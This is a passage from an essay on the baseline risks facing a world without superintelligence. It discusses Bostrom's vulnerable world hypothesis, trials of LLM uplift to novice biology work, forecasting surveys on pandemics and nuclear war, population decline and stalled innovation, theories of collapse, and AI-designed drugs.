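Bostrom states that background risk "looks set to increase", and he gave a general argument for this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

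Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Building one takes rare materials and a large industrial effort, but physicists could not have known this in advance. If anyone could have released the same energy with glass, metal and a battery, a few angry people in each city would have been enough to make cities uninhabitable.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing acts that nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few will want to do great harm. He sets the threshold for devastation far below extinction, at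 the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of half the world economy for more than a decade.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis also includes no date for a catastrophe. If one ball in a million is black, drawing from the urn may be safe for a very long time, and the yearly risk rises only if people draw faster or if later balls are more dangerous. Genetic engineering has become easier, which is some evidence that later balls are more dangerous. But the hypothesis can also be a reason to avoid superintelligence, which might be the black ball or might draw the remaining balls in a few years.

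Economic growth might instead reduce the risk. In an earlier paper that Bostrom cites, Aschenbrenner modelled a "time of perils", in which a society is advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. In that model, faster growth can improve the odds of long-run survival even if it raises the danger at first. This benefit depends on rich societies choosing to spend money on safety.

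Leaving the semi-anarchic condition may not require superintelligence either. One of Bostrom's examples is a worldwide surveillance system in which everyone wears a camera and software flags suspicious behaviour, and narrow AI might be enough for that. The worse problem is that whoever ran the system could use it to oppress everyone else.

### What the figures assume about AI

None of the tournament's figures is a forecast for a world without advanced AI. Participants gave their overall expectations, which included whatever effects they thought AI would have on weapons, politics and medicine. A critic therefore can't get the baseline risk by adding up the non-AI rows.

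Some of the risk in those rows might disappear without AI. Hadshar reports that when forecasters discussed how AI could kill everyone, they mentioned both biological and nuclear weapons. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI and another under engineered pathogens. However they were counted, that attack would not happen in a world that had never built advanced AI.

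The figures could also be too low for a world without AI, because superintelligence might shorten the time in which other disasters could happen. If someone accepts Ord's 9% but expects superintelligence to arrive in thirty years and either destroy humanity or make it safe, the whole 9% risk must fall within those thirty years. At the same yearly rate, a full century without superintelligence would carry a risk of about 27%.

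Forecasters do not seem to have reasoned this way about nuclear war. If they had expected superintelligence to end the danger around 2050, their average yearly risk should have been much lower for the period to 2100 than for the period to 2050. Williams and colleagues give the yearly equivalents for the tournament's nuclear experts as 0.11% to 2030, 0.12% to 2050 and 0.11% to 2100. The superforecasters' rates are about half as high and almost as steady. Both groups may have expected AI to make little difference, or to reduce the risk as much as it increased it.

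The superforecasters may also have been thinking mostly of a world without AGI. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Someone who held both views would have to put the probability of AGI by 2070 below 23%. Medians need not describe any single person, but if the superforecasters did mostly have a world without AGI in mind, their figures are closer than the experts' to a baseline without advanced AI.

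The world would still have AI after a halt in its development. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, people could keep using existing models, so any help those models give attackers would remain part of the background risk.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders first

Bostrom hopes that an aligned superintelligence would reduce the other risks. It could advise governments on the consequences of their decisions, help them avoid war, and counter new biological weapons. He is much less hopeful about the AI that comes just before it. Specialised systems could help more people make deadlier pathogens. They could also control vast swarms of drones, make it harder for people to tell what is true, or raise the stakes between rival powers until they go to war. Medicine would improve too, but new treatments need clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world.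 He concludes that if death rates change dramatically around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall.

The best test so far of whether AI helps would-be bioweapon makers gives him only limited support. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt the kinds of work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used was a harmless one that is common in gene therapy. All the participants could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use leading AI models from the summer of 2025 with the safety filters switched off.

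Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

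Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The statistical range for its main result runs from a 76% reduction in success to an increase of more than two and a half times. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate for a typical task was a 1.4-fold improvement, but that range also included no improvement. AI has also advanced a lot since the summer of 2025. The trial is good evidence that the models of that summer did not turn most novices into competent virologists in two months, but weak evidence about how much later models can help a patient, well-funded group.

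AI helped novices far more with tasks that needed only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when a novice was using them. Together, the two studies suggest that by 2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge novices lacked, but that novices were still held back by a lack of skill in working with cells and equipment. Earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, were too small or too short to be conclusive.

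In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about the laboratory trial. The forecasters' median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but only 5% did. The virologists predicted 40%, and the superforecasters 16%. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined as one with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

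An earlier survey suggests that such conditional estimates are unreliable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems in a written test. Most of them did not expect this until after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Yet in Parry and colleagues' first survey, later that year, the median forecast for a very similar outbreak was still 0.3%. They had asked a different group of people, but the test seems to have mattered less to forecasters once an AI had passed it.

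These epidemics need not come close to ending civilisation. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, models attacks by lone individuals. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The expected result would be 12,000 extra deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, or fewer than one person in 5,000. To argue that such attacks pose an existential risk, one has to argue that AI would also help somebody make something much worse than influenza.

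Governments already ignore good advice about preventing nuclear war, which weakens the hope that better advice from AI would reduce the risk. The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed thought that six policies, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would together halve the risk of nuclear catastrophe. None of the six requires superintelligence, but the experts gave the communications network only a 15% chance of being created, or 25% if somebody spent $500 million promoting it. An AI that could persuade rival governments to trust each other would help much more than one that told them what experts already say.

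Defence against biological attack looks more feasible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their most capable models private and made their safeguards hard to get round, and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. A government that halts AI only after a dangerous model is public cannot make that model private again, because people can keep running their copies.

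## Whether prosperity would last without advanced AI

A civilisation could avoid every war and pandemic and still decline slowly. Its people might have too few children, run short of discoveries they can afford to make, or build institutions that use more resources than they return. Writers who predict decline can mean different things. Growth might slow, with each generation richer than the last but by a smaller margin. Living standards might fall, leaving people poorer than their grandparents. Or humanity might permanently lose most of what it could have achieved. Only this last outcome would compare with an existential catastrophe. If a halt to AI only slowed growth, people could still build superintelligence when the halt ended.

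### How soon the population might shrink

A population stays constant if women have about 2.1 children each. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, an interview on Derek Thompson's website, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde explains that the figure is above 2 because parents have about 105 boys for every 100 girls, and some girls die before they can become mothers. In poor countries, where more children die, the figure is nearer 2.3.

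World fertility fell from about five children per woman in 1950 to 2.2 in 2025. The population is still growing, mainly because the large generations of past decades are now having children. Rhein-Zeitung's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026) reports the UN's main projection, in which the population rises from 8.3 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. In the UN's low scenario, the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and then falls by an average of about 0.5% a year, to 7.0 billion by 2100.

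Wood Mackenzie suspects that the UN's main population projection is too high, though it does not expect the UN to lower it as far as the low scenario (*Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand*, 2026). China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024. Fernández-Villaverde expects the world population to peak in about 30 years, according to a Noah Smith essay reprinted in Asia Times. He points out that statistical agencies have repeatedly revised their fertility figures downwards, and that their projections assume very low birth rates will rise again.

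Fertility won't necessarily settle at the replacement level. Dean Spears, who wrote *After the Spike* (2025) with Michael Geruso, said on Clearer Thinking that fertility has been falling for centuries, from about six children per woman in 1800. He said the population will shrink if the world reaches an average of two and stays there.

Even if Fernández-Villaverde is right about when the world population will start to fall, a thirty-year halt to superintelligence that began now would end at about that time. Depopulation is therefore a much better objection to a halt of several centuries than to one of a few decades. It also matters little on the person-affecting view, since most people now alive will die before the population has fallen far.

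### From fewer people to fewer ideas

A shrinking population could also slow technological progress. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, explored this possibility in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). Most economic models of growth assume that living standards rise because people discover new ideas, which any number of people can use at once. A larger population therefore makes more discoveries, and everyone benefits from each. Jones applied these models to a shrinking population, whereas economists had usually assumed a constant or growing one.

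A simplified version of his model has three equations:

income per person = A^σ

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

N = N₀ × e^(−ηt)

A is the stock of knowledge and N is the population, which falls at a constant rate η. The exponent λ measures how much additional people speed up discovery. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates, and σ measures how much knowledge raises income.

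As N falls towards zero, so does the growth rate of knowledge. Knowledge never shrinks in this model, so income per person keeps rising but approaches a ceiling. If income per person now grows at a rate g, the ceiling is

(1 + g / (γη))^(γ/λ) times today's income, where γ = λσ/β.

Suppose income per person initially grows at 1% a year and the population shrinks at 1% a year. If ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0), the formula becomes e^(g/η), and income levels off at about 2.7 times its present level. With more realistic values of β, it levels off at 1.6 to 1.9 times its present level. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

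Jones says knowledge takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling in the realistic versions of his model, and about 250 years if ideas do not get harder to find. Those times match a population shrinking by 0.5% a year. At the 1% rate of decline he uses to calculate the ceilings, his formulas give about 50 to 75 years, and about 97 years if ideas do not get harder to find.

A small population is much less of a problem than a shrinking one. In the same model, a constant population of any size keeps making discoveries forever, and living standards rise without limit, though more and more slowly. Humanity could therefore avoid the Empty Planet outcome if its population stabilized at two billion.

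A society might raise its birth rate too late to sustain growth. Jones adds a planner who chooses the best birth rate for society, counting the value of the ideas that extra children will have. If the planner takes over early, the birth rate rises, and population and income then grow forever. But once productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, extra people add so little to the large stock of knowledge that even the planner lets the population dwindle. On Jones's figures, an economy that now grows at 1% a year would take roughly two centuries to reach that point. He says these results are not a forecast, and that automation and AI are among the things that could keep growth going.

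### Hanson's several centuries of decline

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects an economic decline and a pause in innovation, starting in about 40 years and lasting several centuries. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says he was wrong to mock science fiction set centuries ahead in which technology had barely advanced. He thinks there is only an "off chance" that human-level AI or much longer lives will arrive before the decline.

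He sets out his reasoning in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*:

1. Most economic growth comes from innovation.
2. Easy innovations come first, which slows progress, but a richer world has more resources and knowledge for finding the harder ones. The two effects have roughly cancelled out, so growth has been steady.
3. If the world economy shrinks to a fraction X of its peak, innovation therefore falls to X of its peak rate, or lower.
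4. A falling population will shrink the world economy.
5. Innovation will then fade until the economy grows again, and will recover only when the economy is back near its old size.

One of Hanson's readers objected that innovation would slow down but not stop, as long as people were around. This is true at any particular date, since an economy at half its peak size would still innovate at up to half the peak rate. Hanson's answer is that if an economy halves every sixty years forever, its total future output is finite, and so is its total future innovation.

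He estimates that amount in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. If a growing economy doubles every D years and a shrinking one of the same initial size halves every H years, the growing one needs only

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

years to produce as much as the shrinking one ever will. The world economy has doubled about every 24 years since 1980. If fertility settles at 1.48 children per woman, the population halves every 60 years, so T is about 43 years. Adding the 30 years of growth that he expects before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the usual pace, counting from about 2024. Other fertility rates give between 58 and 92 years' worth.

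Ninety years of innovation is still a lot, since ninety years ago was 1936. Hanson forecasts a world that becomes much more advanced than ours and then stops advancing for a long time. His "economic decline" is mainly a decline in total output, and in Jones's model, which he cites, consumption per person levels off rather than falling.

Hanson argues that reaching human-level AI before the pause will be "quite a challenge", and that deliberately slowing AI will make it harder. How much harder depends on the length of the delay. On his middle figures, a thirty-year halt starting now would end at about the peak, with all the innovation of the declining years still to come, while a three-century halt would end after 96% of that innovation had happened.

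His argument also affects what a long halt could achieve. If population decline stalled research in general, it would stall safety research too, and further delay would stop making the later attempt to build superintelligence safer. A ban would also become easier to enforce, because better algorithms would arrive more slowly. A three-century halt might therefore be more stable than Scher and colleagues fear, but it might improve safety much less than Miller hopes.

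Hanson thinks governments could raise fertility with large enough payments to parents, financed by debt, but he expects elites to reject the effects on gender equality, long schooling and late marriage. Noah Smith is more doubtful that payments or encouragement would work. On the Jim Rutt Show, in *Robin Hanson on Declining Fertility Rates*, Hanson said his forecast does not depend on any theory of why fertility is falling, because we can see many social processes pushing it down. Those processes support a forecast for the next few decades, but a forecast for several centuries needs some reason to think they will last.

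### When ideas get harder to find

Even a growing population may not be enough to keep progress going. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the number of researchers in various fields with the progress they made. In their best-known case, computer chips, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years only because companies kept hiring more researchers. Each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

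Jones takes β to be about 3 from their case studies, assuming λ and σ are both 1. Each time productivity doubles, it then takes eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. The number of researchers would have to rise by 3% a year forever to sustain productivity growth of 1% a year.

The table uses that version of Jones's model to separate the effect of research getting harder from the effect of a shrinking population. It gives income per person as a multiple of today's. The first column of incomes assumes the number of researchers rises by 3% a year, and the others assume it rises or falls with the population.

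| Years from now | Researchers increase by 3% a year | Population stays constant | Population falls by 1% a year | People left in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.21 | 74% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 37% |
| 300 | 20 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 5% |

After thirty years, income per person is only about 2% lower with a shrinking population than with a constant one. The difficulty of finding new ideas reduces it by about four times as much, and still accounts for most of the lost growth after three centuries, when the population has fallen by 95%. Income per person is higher than today's in every cell of the table, so these two mechanisms can explain why growth might slow, but not why people would become poorer than they are today.

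The measurement behind β is debatable because it counts ideas as percentage improvements. Every doubling of the transistors on a chip counts as the same achievement, even though each doubling adds as many transistors as all the previous ones combined. Someone who counted transistors instead would conclude that chip researchers had become far more productive. Percentages are the right measure for predicting economic growth, which is itself a percentage, but they do not show that scientists are achieving less.

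In his Asia Times essay, Smith applies his doubts about productivity statistics to the future. He argues that the Industrial Revolution mattered because it changed what human life was like, and that new technology could do so again even if AI never causes an economic boom. One of his examples is social media, which has almost eliminated boredom for him.

He is much more worried about birth rates. Over the past decade, he says, fertility in rich countries has fallen from low to very low, mostly because more people never form couples or have children. He calls this "an economic catastrophe if it continues". He suspects phones and social media, partly because the decline happened nearly everywhere at about the same time, though he wants better research. The technology he cites as evidence against stagnation may therefore also be lowering birth rates.

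### From slower growth to falling living standards

A shortage of ideas would not by itself make people poorer, but ageing might. In a shrinking population, each worker has to support more retired people. Smith adds that older workforces seem to raise their productivity more slowly, and that immigration cannot solve the problem once every country has low fertility.

Japan's population has been falling for 15 years and China's for four. *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?*, from the blog Economist Writing Every Day, points out that income per person need not fall when population does. Total output can even keep rising if each worker's productivity grows faster than the workforce shrinks. But Japan is a poor test case for a shrinking world, because it can use ideas discovered elsewhere. Jones notes that each country's living standards depend on the combined population of all the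 countries that produce ideas.

Hanson describes another way people could become poorer. Growing economies invest in systems that are expensive to set up but cheap to run for many customers. With fewer customers, the fixed costs are harder to cover. He expects people to keep patching old systems at increasing cost or to abandon them. He also mentions some advantages of decline, such as less congestion, less environmental harm and more inherited capital per person. He does not estimate the net effect, so his argument shows only that living standards could fall.

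People could also lose knowledge. Jones leaves this out of his main model, but says that if knowledge decayed at a constant rate while the population shrank, living standards would eventually fall. In the version with β = 3 and a population falling by 1% a year, living standards would never fall by more than about a third of 1% a year. At that rate, income per person would take about two centuries to halve.

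The economist Michael Kremer, whom Jones cites, noted an extreme case in which Tasmania's technology declined over thousands of years and the small population of nearby Flinders Island died out. Kremer thought such losses probably mattered little for the world as a whole. A world of 400 million people, about 5% of today's population, would still have far more people than either island did, and it would have libraries to preserve its knowledge.

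### Alexander's reassurance depends on AI

Scott Alexander has argued both that underpopulation is not worth worrying about and that a world without AI would probably end in death or serious decline within a century. He made the first argument in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* (2022), where he calls the claim that underpopulation could cause human extinction "100% false". The projections he used had the world population growing until after 2100, and he thought it would take centuries to fall below its 2022 level, if it ever did. The UN's low scenario has it falling below that level this century, but a population of 7 billion is still far from extinction.

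He also points out that a population can shrink a lot and still be large. By his figures, China would fall to 800 million people by 2100 and Japan to 70 million. In the early 1900s, when Americans and Europeans feared that the Chinese and Japanese would overrun them, there were about 500 million Chinese and 50 million Japanese. He expects ageing societies to cope mostly by making people retire later, which he says "will suck" but won't be an apocalypse.

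He notes that the world produced railways, cars, electricity and radio between 1820 and 1920 with only 10% to 20% of today's population, and takes this as evidence that the easy discoveries came first. He estimates very roughly that science slows about tenfold per century unless the number of researchers grows tenfold. If science would slow to 10% of its present rate by 2100 even without a population decline, a 30% fall in population would reduce that only to 7%.

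These arguments do not depend on AI. But Alexander then gives what he calls his real argument, that "2100 is not a real year". He expects AI, or failing that genetic engineering for intelligence, to transform the world before population decline can matter. He gives a 5% to 10% chance that humanity will get neither, and declines to think much about that case.

A world that banned both would fall in that 5% to 10%, and his grim 2023 estimate is about such a world. The two positions are therefore consistent, but anyone who wants to ban AI for a century can't take comfort from the reassuring one. His suggestion that technological unemployment will be a bigger problem than labour shortages is also much weaker if AI stops improving.

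Still, his earlier arguments imply that birth rates contribute little to the grim estimate. By his own figures, the slowing of science matters far more, and that would slow growth rather than reverse it. A decline like Venezuela's would need another cause, such as bad government.

### Whether high-fertility groups would refill the world

Population decline might eventually reverse, because people who have many children leave more descendants. If those descendants also have large families, the average birth rate rises. Hanson expects small, insular groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews to grow until the world population rises again. He compares them to the fertile Christians who came to dominate a declining Roman Empire.

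Alexander writes that the Amish have about seven children per family, double in number every twenty years and lose few members to ordinary American life. He calculates that if current trends continued, the United States would have 450 million Amish, 100 million Orthodox Jews and 430 million other people by 2250, but he doesn't expect this to happen.

Such extrapolations are very sensitive to the growth rate. A group that doubles every twenty years grows more than 2,000-fold between now and 2250, but one that doubles every forty years grows only about 50-fold. The blogger Kevin Drum replied to Hanson in *I don't think the Amish are the future of America* that such groups have high fertility because they keep women at home and poorly educated. If he is right, their growth depends on each generation of daughters accepting that life while a different one is available nearby. If such a group became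 a majority, it would also have to run the hospitals, power stations and armies that it now leaves to others, which would make it hard to stay insular.

Hanson's forecast does not depend on these particular groups growing, because any lasting tendency to have more children would spread if parents passed it on through genes or upbringing. Smith describes another way fertility could recover. If ageing bankrupted countries and their pension systems collapsed, old people would again depend on their children, so people would again have a reason to have them. This would be miserable, but it would stop the population from vanishing.

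Hanson worries less about population size than about values, and fears that the groups that inherit the world will discard "many values and innovations that we now hold dear". Whether this would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether the loss was permanent. Christians came to dominate Rome, but their descendants had a scientific revolution and an Enlightenment. Several centuries of stagnation under an intolerant majority would be very bad for the people living through them, but humanity could still have most of its future ahead of it.

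### Theories of collapse

Jones and Hanson describe a gradual decline. By contrast, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter tried to explain why so many societies have fallen apart quickly in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Matthew Butterick summarises the book in an essay of the same title.

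According to Tainter, societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, laws, armies and specialists. They use the best solutions first, so each further addition takes more resources and achieves less. Eventually a society uses so much of its resources to maintain what it has that it keeps little in reserve. It then collapses under a war, drought or epidemic that it would once have survived.

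Tainter does not think research can prevent this, because research also has diminishing returns and cannot replace institutions such as courts and armies. He also does not think a country can choose to simplify, because its rivals would dominate it. He expects the next collapse to be global, since complex and interdependent societies now cover the planet. He suggests only developing a new and abundant source of energy, which would postpone the problem.

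Tainter's theory is hard to test against the present because, as he admits, it is difficult to know whether industrial society has reached the point of declining returns. He says only that it inevitably will. Since the theory gives no date, it can't be used to judge whether a thirty-year halt to AI would be dangerous. A worldwide halt would also be evidence against part of the theory, because governments that enforced one would have shown that rivals can agree to hold back.

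Some ecological critics go further and argue that industrial civilisation cannot last. Humans have existed for some 250,000 to 300,000 years, they say, but farming is only about 10,000 years old and heavy use of fossil fuels less than 200. Industry uses up nonrenewable minerals and destroys the living systems that people depend on. They therefore think that industry will probably start to fail this century, and that anyone who expects it to last for thousands of years has the burden of proof.

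The critics are right that industry's short history provides little reassurance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' calculation about human extinction also applies here. If industrial civilisation had faced a 1.15% risk of ending every year, it would still have had one chance in ten of lasting its first 200 years. But a short history is equally compatible with a very long future, so the case for failure needs evidence of particular shortages and kinds of damage. If industrial civilisation will not last, as the critics argue, superintelligence is threatened too, since data centres also need mines, factories and power stations.

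### The record of failed predictions

People have been predicting the end of industrial civilisation for about a century. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) traces the habit to the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that aerial bombing would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. European civilisation survived the Second World War, which killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century.

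In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used computer simulations of population, industry, pollution, food and resources, and concluded that if growth continued unchanged, both population and industrial capacity would probably fall suddenly within a hundred years. In one run, doubling the supply of natural resources brought the fall sooner because pollution grew out of control.

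Palladium replies that food, metals, minerals and fossil fuels are more abundant now than when these books appeared. Rich countries also cleaned up much of their pollution with scrubbers, better landfills and substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals.

This record counts heavily against Ehrlich, whose deadline has passed, and less against *The Limits to Growth*, whose hundred-year timeframe runs until 2072. Butterick reports that when another group reran the simulations with updated data in 2023, the population still collapsed. But a collapse in the simulation does not show that the model is right about the world.

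Some predictions may also have failed because people listened to them. Palladium itself says that most wealthy countries made industry adopt the cleaner technology. A list of predictions that civilisation would end can contain only failures, and Cowen's argument from the history of invention has the same weakness.

Anyone who uses this record to dismiss fears about the baseline will find it awkward to exempt fear of AI, which Palladium also lists among the modern apocalypses. Palladium concedes that each prediction should be evaluated on its own reasoning, and that applies to forecasts of decline without AI as much as to forecasts of extinction with it.

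### Whether humanity could recover

A collapse would rival an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovered from it. Societies have recovered from many disasters. Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki all had more people about a decade after the Second World War than before it. Europe rebuilt after the Thirty Years' War, which killed about 40% of people in the worst-hit regions.

Collapse has not always been a disaster for the people who lived through it. Early states were often hierarchical, unhealthy and dependent on slavery, and some of their subjects may have been better off after they fell. Luke Kemp makes a similar argument in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), but he thinks a collapse now would be much worse because people depend on global systems and states have nuclear weapons.

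All of these recoveries were easier because the rest of the world was still working. Hiroshima could get food, steel and engineers from elsewhere. After a global collapse, survivors would have no outside help, and an isolated people can go on losing technology for thousands of years, as happened in Tasmania. Earlier generations would also have used up the coal and oil nearest the surface. But survivors would inherit vast amounts of refined metal, crops improved over millennia, and books that explained what was possible. There has never been a global industrial collapse, so nobody can say with confidence whether these advantages would outweigh the disadvantages.

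Survivors of a collapse would probably have plenty of time to recover. Even at Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' likely upper bound of 1 in 87,000 a year, natural causes would have only about a 1% chance of wiping out humanity during a thousand-year recovery, and about an 11% chance during a ten-thousand-year one. This bound suits a world after collapse unusually well because it is based on the survival of ancestors who were few and had no industry.

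## Whether progress could continue without superintelligence

The kind of decline that Jones and Hanson describe would take generations, and people could achieve a lot in the meantime. The pessimists themselves endorse narrow AI, brain preservation and human enhancement. If these worked, the baseline would be much better than the 40 more years of life that Bostrom's main models assume. The baseline would be worse if a halt to superintelligence stopped these technologies too.

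### The false-dichotomy objection

When Bostrom's paper appeared on a forum, one reader said it set up a false dichotomy between a superintelligence that can solve almost any problem in medicine or government and a world with no hope of becoming wiser or better coordinated. The reader thought people could get very large benefits from technology, including AI, without making any system both fully general and autonomous. Each gain in wisdom would also make people less likely to take a badly judged gamble. But the reader conceded that AI might spread the means of destruction so widely that only a superintelligence could contain them.

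DaystarEld, another commenter there, asked how likely biotechnology is to defeat ageing within 20, 30 or 40 years. Bostrom models safety progress in eight detailed scenarios but never estimates this probability. He replied to the criticism briefly, without giving numbers. In the paper he says that such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. A long halt would put AGI decades away, so the case he treats as a variation matters most for judging a halt.

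His simplest timing model can show how fast medicine would have to be. Suppose ordinary medicine is certain to cut death rates to his post-superintelligence level in T years, and everyone gets the treatment at once. People now alive who wait for it, and never risk a launch, can expect on average

40 + 1,360 × e^(−T/40)

more years of life. The table shows how soon the treatment would have to arrive for this to beat launching superintelligence at the best time.

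| Risk of a launch today | Yearly fall in that risk | Best time to launch | Treatment must arrive within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 18 years |
| 50% | 5% | 8.8 years | 25 years |
| 95% | 10% | 15.5 years | 24 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31.4 years | 81 years |

For someone who thinks a launch today would probably go well, never launching would be the better choice only if medicine defeated ageing within about a decade, whereas for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares, medicine could take most of a century. Smaller medical advances hardly matter in this model. If ordinary medicine gave everyone twenty more years, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching would fall only from 97% to 96%.

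### Medicine aided by narrow AI

Some of the best clinical evidence for AI-designed medicines comes from rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to block and to design a molecule that blocks it. Researchers in China then gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, alongside their usual medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

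The researchers measured how much air patients could forcibly breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this volume rose by 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives the smallest medically important change as about 80 millilitres, and describes the trial as one of the first randomised trials to show positive mid-stage results for an AI-designed drug.

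This success is real but small. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual cases could have shifted the averages, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug prolongs life. The drug remains investigational, according to *Cardiovascular complications in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. A second trial of similar length, planned for 60 patients in the United States, could check the result but would not show whether patients live longer.

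AI seems to have saved time mainly in the laboratory. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to choosing a drug candidate, which usually takes three to five years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that this figure comes from the industry. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes an earlier AI-designed compound whose much-quoted timeline left out the time spent developing the model. Even on Insilico's figures, AI saved 1.5 to 3.5 years, all of it before any patient took the drug. The trials still take years, and an old person who survives one disease is soon at risk from another.

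Narrow AI could therefore help many people now alive, but one promising lung drug is little evidence of whether narrow AI could defeat ageing. Forecasts of much faster progress usually assume that AI keeps improving. Amodei, for example, wrote in August 2026 that it would be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years. A reader of Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* guessed that a world without ageing might be 50 to 100 years away with superintelligence and over 1,000 years away without it, but gave no calculation for either figure.

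### AI that people already have

If AI capabilities stopped improving, people could still find more uses for existing models. In an online debate about pausing AI, one participant predicted that if AI stayed at its 2027 level, economic growth would still rise comfortably above 5% a year as companies adapted it to robotics and other work. The participant also expected robots to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030 even with a pause. An opponent was confident that robots would not replace that much labour by then, with or without a pause, and added that limits on chips would slow robotics too, because developers train robots partly in simulations.

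Neither of them offered a model, so the 5% figure is only an informed guess. If growth stayed at 5% for thirty years, the economy would become 4.3 times as large, compared with only about a third larger at 1%. But a fixed technology should give a temporary boost, because growth slows again once companies have found most of its uses. Ten years at 5% followed by twenty at 1% would roughly double the economy. That would be a good outcome for a thirty-year halt, but the boost would not keep growth high for three centuries.

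The opponent compared pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have stopped progress in many other fields. A halt that let people keep existing models would be more like a ban on better generators, though in 1880 even that would have prevented most of the benefits electricity later brought. The comparison is a stronger argument against a long halt than a short one. As with electricity, the harm from a halt would also depend on when it started, because the models available become more useful every year.

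### Brain preservation

Brain preservation uses chemicals and cold to stop a dying person's brain from decaying. It assumes that long-term memories and personality depend mainly on the connections between neurons, which survive for a time after the heart stops. Nobody has revived a preserved person. In surveys by researchers who support brain preservation, the median neuroscientist gave a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would retain long-term memories, and doctors typically gave a 25% chance that such a patient could ever be revived.

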